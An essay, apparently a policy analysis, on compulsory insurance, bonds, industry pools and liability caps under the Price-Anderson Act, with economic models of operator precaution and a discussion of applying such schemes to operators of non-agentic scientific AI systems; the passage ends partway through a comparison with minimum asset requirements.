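# Compulsory insurance and liability caps for licensed operators: the Price-Anderson Act and scientific AI

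## Insurance and bonds as conditions of a licence

The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, governs who pays for a nuclear accident. It now requires every company that runs a commercial power reactor, as a condition of the reactor's licence, to buy liability insurance and join a pool in which the whole industry shares the cost of a member's accident once that member's own policy runs out. In return, the Act sets a liability cap, which limits what the operator and the rest of the industry owe the public for a single accident.

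Financial responsibility rules require an operator to prove, before it starts work, that it can pay for harm it may do to others. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) lists American businesses besides reactors that are under a similar duty, including landfills, ships that carry oil, hazardous waste plants, offshore rigs, underground petrol tanks and mines. Several researchers now propose the same requirement for developers of the most capable AI systems. It might also suit a company that runs an AI system for answering scientific questions, where harmful use is a greater worry than malfunction.

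### Why a regulator asks first

A court orders a company to pay damages only after the harm is done, and by then the company may have gone bankrupt, dissolved itself or moved its assets abroad. Boyd collected figures on how often this happens with environmental claims in the United States. The country had an estimated 190,000 abandoned underground petroleum tanks. A federal fund for oil spills had paid out $262 million since 1990 and recovered $49 million of it, about 19%, from the parties responsible. The Coast Guard put the recovery rate at 60%, but counted only closed cases. Mackie and Besco (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* that when the operator of an energy project defaults, the burden passes to local communities, taxpayers and the environment.

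The first aim is compensation. Requiring proof of funds in advance means that someone solvent can pay the claim, and it can also speed up payment. With some instruments, the regulator can draw the money almost at once, and the operator then has to go to court to show that it owed nothing.

The second aim is to prevent accidents. Paying for cover puts the expected cost of an accident in an operator's accounts every year, including years without one. Whoever sells the cover also puts its own capital at risk. Boyd argues that insurers, banks and bonding companies will therefore inspect the operator, charge less to firms with a serious safety programme, and in extreme cases refuse to cover a firm at all. Where the law makes cover a condition of the licence, that refusal prevents the firm from operating.

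A scheme can achieve one of these two aims without the other. For example, a fund that charges every member the same fee may pay victims promptly while giving no member any extra reason to be careful.

### Judgment-proof operators and moral hazard

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. This weakens its incentive to prevent accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but this person can lose at most $100,000, so their own expected loss is only $1,000. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would reduce the expected harm by $1,000 but the person's own expected loss by only $100.

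If the law requires a $500,000 policy, a fair premium is $5,000 a year. If the insurer can see how careful the customer is, the same improvement lowers the premium by $500. The incentive is still half of what it should be, but it is five times as large as before.

Large firms can be judgment-proof too, if the possible accident is large enough. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million. Firms may even arrange to be small to limit their liability. Boyd cites a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who compared the number of small American firms in 1967 and in 1980, by which time courts routinely applied strict liability (liability for harm even without carelessness). They attributed a 20% rise in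 small corporations to the wish to avoid strict liability.

This also explains why the insurance has to be compulsory. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's 1986 example, a party with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on liability they could never have been made to pay. But a mandate can shut out a small operator who cannot pay the premium in advance, even if their work is worth more than the risk it brings.

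Insurance brings a second problem, moral hazard, which is the loss of care that follows when someone else bears the cost of harm. Suppose an operator that can pay in full has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and could halve that chance for $4,000. Without insurance, it will spend the $4,000 because that saves it $10,000 in expected liability. With full insurance at a flat $20,000 a year, the precaution saves the operator nothing, so a purely self-interested operator drops it. If the insurer can instead check the precaution and charge a risk-based premium, lowered to $10,000 for those who take it, the operator will spend the $4,000 again.

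Whether compulsory insurance makes an operator more careful depends largely on what the insurer can observe. Shavell's 1986 paper distinguishes roughly between equipment and conduct. An insurer can easily verify that a safety device is in place, but it may not know how well a utility trains its control-room staff, and insurance will make the utility laxer about that training. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists tools that insurers have besides price: deductibles that leave part of the loss with the customer, monitoring, safety standards as a condition of cover, and refusal to pay when the customer broke the terms. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has an interest in the answer.) By his test, insurance reduces harm if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. This is not guaranteed, and he acknowledges that researchers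 have documented insurers who failed to achieve it.

### The instruments

A regulator can accept several kinds of proof that an operator can pay for harm it causes. They differ in whose money compensates victims, when the operator bears the cost, and whether any outsider has a reason to monitor the operator.

| Instrument | Whose money pays the claim | When the operator pays | Who watches the operator |
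|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | An outside insurer's, up to the policy limit | A premium in advance | The insurer |
| Bond | A guarantor's (surety bond) or the operator's own pledged assets (collateral bond) | A fee or a deposit in advance; with a surety, the full sum later if the surety recovers it | The surety, or the regulator that holds the deposit |
| Letter of credit | A bank's, on the regulator's demand | A fee in advance, then repayment to the bank | The bank, as a lender |
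| Self-insurance | The operator's own | Only after the harm | The regulator, through the operator's accounts |
| Captive | That of an insurer which the operator itself owns | A premium in advance, which stays within the group | The operator's own staff and the insurance regulator |
| Mutual | That of an insurer which its customers own together | A premium in advance, sometimes with later calls for more | The other members, through their insurer |
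| Pool | The members' jointly | A fee in advance, or a share after one member's accident | The other members, if the rules let them |

Insurance and bonds can look the same to a victim, but they affect the operator differently. Insurance permanently transfers the loss to the insurer. With a surety bond, a surety company guarantees the operator's obligation and must pay the regulator if the operator does not meet it, as EHS Daily Advisor explains for coal mines, but the obligation remains the operator's. An operator with a bond should therefore have more reason to be careful than one with insurance, at least while it is solvent. Bonds work best where a regulator can estimate the cost in advance, as with restoring a mine, and less well where the loss could be nothing or billions.

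A letter of credit is the crudest of these tools. A National Academies Press text on construction contracts describes it as a bank's irrevocable promise to pay when the beneficiary asks, generally without proof. The bank has good reason to check whether its customer can repay, but less reason to study the customer's safety practices.

Self-insurance costs the operator least but is the weakest proof that it can pay. Most American programmes let a rich firm with a good credit rating qualify on its own balance sheet, and the Environmental Protection Agency accepts corporate financial tests and corporate guarantees in its *Financial Assurance in Superfund Settlements*. That proof can disappear if the firm fails. Coal companies in some states could "self-bond" based on their own finances. EPOnline's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018) reports that Congress's audit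 office advised Congress to consider ending the practice after hearing about bankruptcies and falling demand for coal.

A captive raises a milder form of the same doubt, because the premium stays within the corporate group and no outsider has money at stake unless the captive buys cover of its own. Trout would bar pure captives from any AI mandate for developers and would prefer a mutual, whose members all lose when one of them is careless. Pools vary in whether they share that feature. In the coal scheme that EHS Daily Advisor describes, operators pay a fee on every ton they mine, whatever their record of cleaning up, and the fund restores sites that members abandon. The Price-Anderson pool instead charges its members a retrospective premium, collected only after damages from an accident exceed one operator's policy.

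### An AI system without goals of its own

Much current AI development aims at agents, systems that plan and act to reach a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative for science, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by simplicity and fit. Its inference machine uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. The system learns from a fixed body of data, is not rewarded for any effect of its answers on the world, and should keep no memory from one question to the next. Researchers could use it to find the experiments whose results would best separate the rival theories, and would then do those experiments themselves.

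Scientific AI here means a system that predicts, explains and answers scientific questions without pursuing goals of its own. Related narrow systems already exist, such as programs that predict how proteins fold, but the general version is still a design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions about training, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is small. They give requirements for the step that prepares the data, but no finished algorithm.

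If the design works, it largely removes one much-feared source of harm, a machine with hidden aims, and the remaining risk comes mostly from people. An honest and accurate predictor may well be more useful to a poisoner than an unreliable one. Bengio and his co-authors warn in their 2025 paper that a bad actor could ask the system how to build a dangerous new weapon. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by asking what to do next, doing it, feeding back the result and asking again. Their 2026 proof does not cover human misuse, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, repeats the exclusion. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

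For an insurer or a regulator it matters a good deal how the harm comes about.

A customer who misuses the system does so through access the operator has granted, so the operator can check who they are, limit what they may ask, keep records and cut them off. In the 2026 design, a separate layer of software, the guardrail, estimates the harm an answer might do and withholds the answer above a set threshold. Misuse is hard to identify because a question about how a toxin survives heat could come from a food-safety laboratory or from someone planning an attack.

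*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) counts a stolen system that speeds up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among the possible catastrophes of AI development. The guardrail gives little protection against this misuse because it sits outside the predictor, and a thief who copies the model need not run the guardrail. The operator's only useful precautions are computer security and trustworthy staff, both of which must be in place before the theft.

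An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, the predictor might be wrong about a drug's safety because it had too little data. Harm also counts as an accident if a customer builds an agent around the predictor to make money and then loses control of the agent, although the 2025 paper treats that case as misuse.

Trout argues that insurance may reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks, because attackers cannot insure themselves against their own attacks. He is surely right about attackers, but his argument does not address operators whose carelessness may have allowed an attack. Kierans and colleagues say that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to carry a similar responsibility. Operators might be able to insure against that kind of liability.

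### A licence that asks for no money

American law already has a permit system for dangerous materials that people might misuse. A laboratory may hold select agents, the germs and toxins on a federal list, only with a certificate of registration under Part 73 of Title 42 of the federal regulations. The conditions in eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, as they stood in August 2026, mainly concern people and places. The laboratory must name a Responsible Official. The Attorney General assesses the security risk of that official, the institution, and those who own or control it. Government bodies and public universities are exempt from the last two assessments. Officials may inspect the site and ask for its security, biosafety and incident response plans before they issue the certificate, which covers one physical location and lasts at most three years.

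These conditions do not require the laboratory to have insurance, a bond or any other proof that it could pay for an outbreak. The summary of HHS's original interim rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, does not mention financial responsibility either. It lists requirements for registration, risk assessments, safety and security plans, training, controls on transfers, records, inspections and notifications. The system is meant to prevent misuse directly, by vetting people and inspecting sites.

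That is a reason for caution about applying the nuclear model to scientific AI, though not a decisive one. The registration rules are clearly written for applicants that include government agencies and public universities, which are less likely to go bankrupt than a young technology company. Inspectors can also visit a laboratory and check its freezers, whereas an AI operator may serve very many customers it never meets.

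Requiring operators of scientific AI to buy insurance, post a bond or join a pool might add a financial incentive to checks of this kind. It would do so if the cost reflected the risk of misuse, so that a company that screens its customers and guards its model well pays less than one that does not. The other half of the Price-Anderson bargain, the liability cap, might weaken an operator's reasons to prevent the worst misuse, because harm above the cap costs the operator nothing, just as further harm costs a judgment-proof firm nothing once its assets are gone.

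## What the Price-Anderson Act requires and limits

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, most people in the debate thought that electric utilities and reactor suppliers would stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability, according to the non-partisan Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The amounts and who pays them have changed considerably since then, but the Act still caps liability in exchange for guaranteed cover.

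### From federal money to an industry pool

Under the 1957 terms, the operator of a large reactor carried $60 million of private insurance, and the federal government agreed to indemnify the operator, meaning it would pay what the operator owed, for up to $500 million more. The act capped liability for one accident at the combined $560 million, so taxpayers backed almost 90% of the coverage.

Congress then shifted the burden to the industry in stages, as recorded in the amendment notes to OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, the text of the Act. A 1965 amendment cut the federal indemnity by a dollar for every dollar of required private cover above $60 million. In 1975 Congress created the pool and set the retrospective premium at $2 million to $5 million for each reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity.

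These two changes gradually eliminated the government's share of the cover. For example, $160 million of insurance and $5 million from each of 80 reactors add up to $560 million, which leaves no federal share. The industry's cover reached that level in 1982, and federal indemnity for large reactors ended. Since then the cap has risen along with the industry's cover.

The largest increase came in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, payable at no more than $10 million a year, and tied the maximum to inflation. In 2005 it raised the maximum to $95.8 million and the annual limit to $15 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised them to about $158 million and $24.7 million.

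The Act's authority to cover new reactors expires at the end of 2065, but reactors that already have Price-Anderson cover keep it for as long as they operate. The Congressional Research Service counts five extensions of the Act. The latest was part of a 2024 spending law, the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act (P.L. 118-47), and runs for 40 years. Earlier extensions mostly lasted between 10 and 22 years. The government's next formal reports on whether to keep or change the system are due at the end of 2061.

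### What an operator needs before it starts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and sets the amount of coverage each one needs. For a large reactor, the primary layer must equal the most insurance that private insurers offer at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. That amount is now $500 million per site, regardless of how many reactors the site has.

Only one insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or roughly 0.2% of the sum insured. *Position Statement #54* from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, says the pool can offer this much cover because its member insurers keep about two-thirds of the risk under each policy and pass the rest to a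 nuclear industry insurer and to reinsurers around the world.

Under eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, an operator can cover this layer with its own resources instead of insurance if three years of audited accounts clearly show that they are adequate. Either way, the operator must file proof with the NRC, which may suspend or revoke the licence if the cover falls short.

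The retrospective premium needs a different kind of proof because the operator may never have to pay it. Each year the operator must show that it could pay if an accident happened elsewhere. It can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a standing loan arrangement or government securities held in escrow. It can also submit a certified statement that its cash flow or reserves would cover the premium within three months.

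If an operator still fails to pay its share, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien (a legal claim) on all the operator's property. An operator that can afford to reimburse the NRC but fails to within 120 days faces a 30-day suspension of its licence and may lose it. The government therefore initially bears the risk that a member of the pool defaults, and victims should not have to wait while it pursues the money.

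The full amount available for one accident at a large reactor is:

- $500 million from the primary layer;
- $15.01 billion from retrospective premiums, at $158,026,000 for each of 95 reactors;
- $0.75 billion from a 5% surcharge on those premiums, which operators owe only if claims and legal costs exceed the first two sums.

That makes $16.26 billion, usually rounded to $16.3 billion. The country had 94 operating reactors in March 2026, as Fletcher (2026) reports in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*. The pool's ninety-fifth member is Unit 1 at San Onofre, which no longer operates.

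The liability cap for a large reactor is this total. Congress did not derive it from an estimate of how much harm a reactor could do. If one reactor left the pool, the cap would fall by about $166 million, even though the remaining reactors would be no safer. The American Nuclear Society cites estimates of the off-site cost of a severe accident that the NRC compiled in 2021 from operators' own risk analyses. They range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The cap is well above the lowest estimate but less than 30% of the highest.

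A pool like this also depends on having many members. If five AI companies formed one on the same terms, their retrospective premiums would raise about $790 million.

The Price-Anderson Act provides federal indemnity only where the required cover is below $560 million. A large reactor's liability ends at the cap. The Congressional Research Service writes that the NRC indemnifies large reactors against awards above the cap, which might wrongly suggest that the government pays the excess.

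### Bringing a claim

Suppose a release of radioactive material forces a family living near a plant to leave home. Their home insurance will not cover their losses, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. They can instead claim under Price-Anderson insurance for illness, injury, property damage and reasonable living expenses during the evacuation. The insurers may pay emergency money immediately without requiring the family to give up later claims, as they did for evacuees after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

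A family harmed by a release does not need to work out which company caused it, because the operator's cover protects anyone who may be legally responsible for the accident, whatever their connection with the operator. This arrangement is called channelling. If a supplier delivered a faulty pump and a contractor installed it badly, both could still be liable under the American system, but the operator's cover would pay the damages. The American Nuclear Society argues that many suppliers would otherwise have refused to work for the industry. The arrangement also means that a supplier pays the public no damages for its mistakes, as long as the claims stay within the cover.

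Applied to scientific AI, the same arrangement, usually called omnibus cover, would extend the operator's insurance to its cloud provider, its data suppliers and possibly its customers. A law that copied it would probably have to exclude customers who deliberately misused the system.

All the lawsuits can go to a single federal court, the district court for the place where the accident happened. If someone sues in a state court, either the defendant or the NRC can have the case moved there. This rule applied only to the most serious accidents until Congress extended it to all accidents in 1988. The district court's chief judge may appoint a panel of judges to group similar claims, decide which kinds to hear first and assign them to particular judges.

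The family has less to prove if the accident is serious enough. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which broadly means a severe release, the operator gives up most of its legal defences. The NRC writes these waivers into insurance policies and indemnity agreements in advance. The operator can no longer argue that it took proper care, that the claimant was partly to blame, or that it is immune as a charity or public body. It also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the claimant sues within three years of when they learned, or reasonably could have learned, of the harm and its cause. This matters for cancers that appear decades after the accident. Until 1988, the Act set an outer limit of twenty years from the accident.

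In effect, the waivers make the operator strictly liable. The family still has to show that the accident caused their harm, and the operator can still object that they failed to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. The waivers also do not help a claimant who deliberately caused the accident. They apply only to extraordinary occurrences, so the American Nuclear Society's comparison of the whole system with no-fault car insurance holds only for those accidents. After a smaller release, the operator's carelessness may be the main question in the case.

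The Act also restricts punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Courts may not award them against anyone for whom the United States must make payments under an indemnity agreement covering the accident. This clearly protects the small reactors and government contractors that still have federal indemnity. Its effect on large reactors is less certain. The government no longer indemnifies them for damages, which suggests that the rule does not cover them. However, their agreements with the NRC commit the agency to paying premiums that a pool member fails to pay, and a defendant might argue that this commitment is enough for the rule to apply.

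### Two accidents

The table applies the current figures to two imaginary accidents at a large reactor. It assumes that every claim is valid and that legal costs are included in the totals.

| | $2 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer of the site | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $1.50 billion | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | None | $0.75 billion |
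| Above the cap | None | $33.74 billion |
| Total charge per reactor | $15.8 million | $165.9 million |
| Time to collect from the pool | Within a year | Seven years |

In the $2 billion accident, American Nuclear Insurers pays first, up to $500 million. Operators can be charged as soon as claims seem likely to exceed that amount. The remaining $1.5 billion comes to $15.8 million for each of the 95 reactors, which is below the yearly limit of $24.7 million per reactor. The pool could therefore raise it all in one year, and victims would receive full compensation without help from Congress.

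The operator that had the accident pays the same $15.8 million per reactor as every other operator. If it owns one reactor, that payment covers less than 1% of the harm to the public. A company with 20 reactors would pay $316 million even if its plants had perfect safety records.

The operator may also lose the reactor and the income from it, and it has to clean up the site. A separate NRC rule requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for the cleanup. This insurance does not compensate neighbours, and the liability cap does not limit what the operator loses on its own property.

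The $50 billion accident begins in the same way, but the available money soon has to be rationed. The yearly limit keeps the pool's payments to about $2.35 billion, so only around $2.85 billion is available in the first year, including the primary layer. The operators pay the yearly maximum for six years and the remaining $17.6 million per reactor in the seventh.

Victims do not always have to wait that long. If valid claims in any year exceed what the pool can collect, the NRC must ask Congress to advance the difference, or borrow it from the Treasury if Congress has approved this. The industry repays this loan with interest through later premiums, and the liability cap stays the same.

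An insurer or any other interested person can ask the district court to find that claims may exceed the cap. After such a finding, the insurers and the pool may pay out no more than 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The NRC must submit a plan for dividing the rest among personal injuries, damaged property and illnesses not yet discovered. The plan can give some groups of claimants priority over others. If all claimants were paid the same proportion of their losses, each would get about 33 cents for every dollar of harm.

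The United States also belongs to an international convention on nuclear damage whose members supplement one another's compensation. The NRC says this supplement is currently up to about $57 million for an American accident, around 0.1% of the claims in this example.

The cap could be much higher if several reactors caused the harm at once. The Congressional Research Service considers an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, with releases from three reactors on one site, and counts a separate round of pool payments for each reactor. The cap would then be $47.8 billion, and a $50 billion disaster would leave $2.2 billion uncovered. Operators would owe nearly $500 million for each of the 95 reactors. The NRC could reduce the yearly charges after more than one accident in a year, but operators would still owe the difference later, with interest.

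### Above the cap

Victims of the single-reactor accident would depend on Congress for the remaining $33.7 billion. The Act commits Congress to review the accident thoroughly and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation. This language is stronger than the NRC's summary, which says Congress is committed to deciding whether more disaster relief is required.

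Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President must send Congress an estimate of the uncompensated harm, possible sources of funding, and at least one plan for compensating all valid claims. The Senate has an accelerated timetable for voting on a plan, with 20 days in committee and no more than ten hours of debate. However, the Act names no source of funds for this compensation, sets no minimum payment and cannot force a future Congress to approve any payment.

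The Supreme Court gave weight to this commitment when it upheld the liability cap as constitutional in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), even though a victim could not sue to collect on the promise.

The industry's protection above the cap is also incomplete, because the Act expressly leaves Congress free to raise the money through a levy on licensed operators and requires the President to consider such measures. An operator knows the most that courts can make it pay, but a very large accident could still lead to a new tax on the whole industry. The effect of that prospect on anyone's behaviour is hard to judge, since the size of the levy and the way Congress would divide it are unknown.

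### Small reactors

Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity are outside the pool and remain under a version of the 1957 arrangement. The operator buys a modest insurance policy, the government indemnifies it for up to $500 million above that, and the Act caps liability at $560 million or slightly less.

For most of these reactors, the NRC works out the required insurance from a formula:

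required cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, usually about three times its electrical output. The population factor rises from 1 to 2 with the number of people living nearby, and gives more weight to those close to the reactor. The result must be between $4.5 million and $74 million. A reactor with 250 megawatts of thermal power needs about $46 million of cover in a thinly populated area, and the full $74 million where the factor is 1.6 or higher. The formula is a rough measure of the harm an accident might do, and doesn't account for how well the operator runs the plant.

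If that reactor had $74 million of insurance and caused a $2 billion accident, its insurer would pay $74 million and the government $486 million. The remaining $1.44 billion would be above the cap. Owners of large reactors would contribute nothing. If the same accident happened at a large plant, victims would receive full compensation.

The operator also pays very little for the government's promise. The Act sets an annual fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal power, or $7,500 for this reactor. The average insurance premium at a one-reactor site is about $1.1 million. The two are not directly comparable, because the government pays only after the insurer does and this reactor is smaller, but a flat fee this small is plainly not an attempt to price the risk.

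Small modular reactors, which companies plan to build in factories and install in groups, don't fit these categories well. The American company NuScale's design has up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. The Congressional Research Service notes that one policy of up to $74 million would cover the entire plant, even though it could produce 462 megawatts. A single reactor of that output would need $500 million of insurance and would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere.

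Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts join the pool, but since 2005 several on the same site have counted as one if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. In September 2026 the NRC approved the first construction permit for a small modular reactor in the United States (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). The reactor, planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, will have a capacity of 300 megawatts, the most this rule allows per reactor. An operator with four such units on one site would owe a single retrospective premium of up to $165.9 million, compared with up to $664 million if each unit counted separately.

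The insurance rules have changed little in 2026. In March the NRC extended them to reactors licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules that covers all reactor technologies, but did not change the required amounts.

A larger change may come with microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. In May 2026 the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed a faster way to license them. The NRC suggests that they may pose less risk than existing plants. If its review of an application confirmed this, the NRC would reduce the insurance the operator must carry and could also lower the indemnity fee. A presidential order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026)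 described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under that order.

The smallest reactors already need little insurance. A reactor with 5 megawatts of thermal power needs just $2.5 million, and the government's $500 million makes up 99.5% of the cover. Reducing the insurance further would hardly change what victims could recover, but the insurer would have less of its own money at risk and so less reason to monitor the operator.

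Universities and other nonprofit educational institutions need no insurance for reactors they use in teaching. The institution bears the first $250,000 of liability, and the government indemnifies it for up to $500 million. An AI law with a similar exemption would not require insurance from some of the laboratories most likely to run a scientific system.

### Energy Department contractors

The Department of Energy hires contractors to run its nuclear facilities, including sites that have made material for weapons. In 2005 Congress capped their liability at $10 billion per accident, and adjustments for inflation had raised the cap to $16.6 billion by 2023. For accidents outside the United States, the cap is $2 billion, up from $500 million before 2024.

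The sums resemble those for large commercial reactors, but the money comes from the government. The department indemnifies its contractors for their full liability and may, but need not, require them to carry some insurance. Neither the contractor nor any other company in the industry would owe the public anything after an accident. The government would normally pay everything in a $2 billion accident, and in a $50 billion accident it would pay $16.6 billion before the matter went to Congress.

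Because liability gives these contractors almost no financial reason to be careful, the government relies on penalties. The department can fine a contractor for breaking nuclear safety rules, and employees and directors who break them "knowingly and willfully" can face criminal charges. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed the management fee it earns under the contract.

The department can fine an operator for a dangerous practice before anyone is hurt, whereas liability applies only after harm. But a fine requires a rule that already forbids the practice and an inspector who finds the violation. Liability gives an operator reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions, at least up to the amount it could lose. A scheme that combined full indemnity with fines would remove that incentive, which could be a serious weakness for scientific AI, where regulators are still working out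 which precautions prevent misuse.

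## What economic theory predicts about compulsory insurance, pools and caps

Economists usually analyze accident law by asking how much a self-interested operator would spend on precautions. Each extra dollar makes an accident less likely, and the operator stops spending when the next dollar would reduce its expected payments by less than a dollar. Insurance, pools and liability caps all change what the operator expects to pay, so they can change how careful it is.

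### How much precaution an operator buys

Shavell used much the same model in 1986 and 2005. Under strict liability, the operator chooses its yearly spending on precaution, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × L

Here p(x) is the chance of harm that year, which falls as spending x rises, and L is what the operator would lose if the harm happened. The operator has as much reason as society to prevent the harm when L equals the full harm, but spends too little when L is smaller.

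Suppose someone could misuse a scientific AI system to cause $50 billion of harm. (The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.) With no precautions the chance of this is 2% a year, and every $20 million of spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. With money in millions of dollars:

p(x) = 0.02 × e^(−x/20)

The last dollar of precaution just pays for itself when 0.001 × L × e^(−x/20) = 1. Solving for x gives

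x = 20 × ln(L / 1,000)

and the remaining yearly chance of harm is 20/L. An operator with $1 billion or less to lose spends nothing.

| What the operator would lose (L) | Yearly spending on precaution | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (full liability) | $78 million | 0.04% | $20 million |
| $16 billion (a liability cap) | $55 million | 0.125% | $62.5 million |
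| $2 billion (an uninsured firm's assets) | $14 million | 1% | $500 million |

The formula affects the exact percentages but not their ordering. Shavell proved under fairly general assumptions that a strictly liable operator takes less care when it has less to lose.

### Rich firms and poor firms

Now suppose the law caps liability at $16 billion, close to the present figure for a large American reactor, and requires every operator to insure for the full amount. Suppose also that the insurer can see every precaution an operator takes and charges a fair premium, equal to the chance of harm times $16 billion.

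A firm with $2 billion in assets that spends $14 million on precaution has a 1% chance of causing the harm, so its premium is $160 million. If it raises its spending to $55 million, the chance falls to 0.125% and the premium to $20 million. The firm saves $140 million in premiums every year by spending about $42 million more on precaution, regardless of how much it could pay after a disaster.

The same law has the opposite effect on a firm worth $100 billion. Without a cap, this firm could lose the full $50 billion, so it would spend $78 million on precautions. With the cap, it is liable for only $16 billion and cuts its spending to $55 million. The chance of harm roughly triples, from 0.04% to 0.125%.

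So if premiums track precaution, a cap combined with compulsory insurance raises care in firms poorer than the cap and lowers it in firms richer than the cap. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, relies on the first effect. Citing a 1993 article by the legal scholar Kyle Logue, he argues that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay, and that lawmakers can improve on this by requiring insurance and setting the cap well above what operators own. This argument holds only if no operator is richer than the cap. In his 2025 article, Trout judged it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but plausible that it would bankrupt many AI start-ups. A cap of about that size, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore probably lower care at those four companies and could raise it at many start-ups.

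In the example, making one poor firm more careful lowers expected harm by $437.5 million a year, while making one rich firm less careful raises it by $42.5 million. The reduction is larger because the poor firm had skipped the first precautions, which are the cheapest and do the most good.

The gain comes from the compulsory insurance, though. The cap causes the loss, and no cap in this model makes anyone more careful. A law could require $16 billion of cover and leave liability above that unlimited. The poor firm would then be at least as careful as under the cap, because its own assets would also be at stake, and the rich firm would still face the full $50 billion.

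Trout's main argument for a cap is that premiums would be prohibitive without one. I don't think this follows from the need for insurance alone, since ordinary liability policies have limits, and an insurer can limit its coverage to $16 billion even if its customer is liable for more. The argument is more convincing when applied to investors, who may refuse to risk everything they have put into a company.

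A cap also weakens the incentive to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller. Suppose a faster way to cut off a suspicious customer would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $20 billion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.125%, this precaution is worth $37.5 million a year to the public but nothing to an operator whose liability stops at $16 billion in either case. An article in Noema makes the same point about AI harm that exceeds both a company's assets and its insurance, and proposes punitive damages as a remedy.

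The results also depend on strict liability. Under a negligence rule, an operator that took proper care owes nothing, so it has a much stronger reason to meet the required standard. If a court required $78 million of precaution in the example, an operator that could lose $20 billion would comply, because falling short would cost it about $80 million a year in precaution and expected damages. An operator that could lose only $16 billion would narrowly prefer to be negligent, because falling short would cost it about $75 million. A cap might therefore do little harm under a negligence rule if it is high enough and courts can tell what proper care was, though the second condition is hard to meet for a new technology.

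### When the premium is flat

So far the insurer has seen everything. If it sees nothing, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same.

If liability is capped at $16 billion and an operator is insured for all of it at a flat premium, precautions save the operator no money, so it spends nothing on them. The chance of harm rises to 2%, twice that for the uninsured firm with $2 billion, and the insurer has to charge $320 million a year to break even. Shavell showed in 1986 that, in general, compulsory full cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care and to no care if they cannot.

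The operator also loses, because it pays $320 million a year for cover. If its insurer could monitor it, the operator would pay $75 million for precaution and premium together. A well-run company should therefore want an insurer to inspect it.

Insurance reduces precaution much less when liability is uncapped. Suppose the $2 billion firm buys the same $16 billion of cover at a flat price, but still owes the remaining $34 billion of harm. It would lose everything it owns in a disaster, so it still spends about $12 million on precaution, compared with $14 million when uninsured. The chance of harm is 1.1% instead of 1%. Precaution falls slightly because the firm has less to lose after paying the premium of about $175 million. Shavell called this premium-related moral hazard in 2005. If liability were capped at the insured amount, the firm would spend nothing on precaution.

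An alternative to compulsory insurance is to require operators to own a minimum amount of assets, excluding insurance. Shavell compared the two requirements using an example in arbitrary units. An accident does 100 of harm, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its chance from 15% to 10%. People with assets of 50 take the precaution because it saves them 2.5 in expected liability, but people with assets of 20 don't because it would save them only 1.

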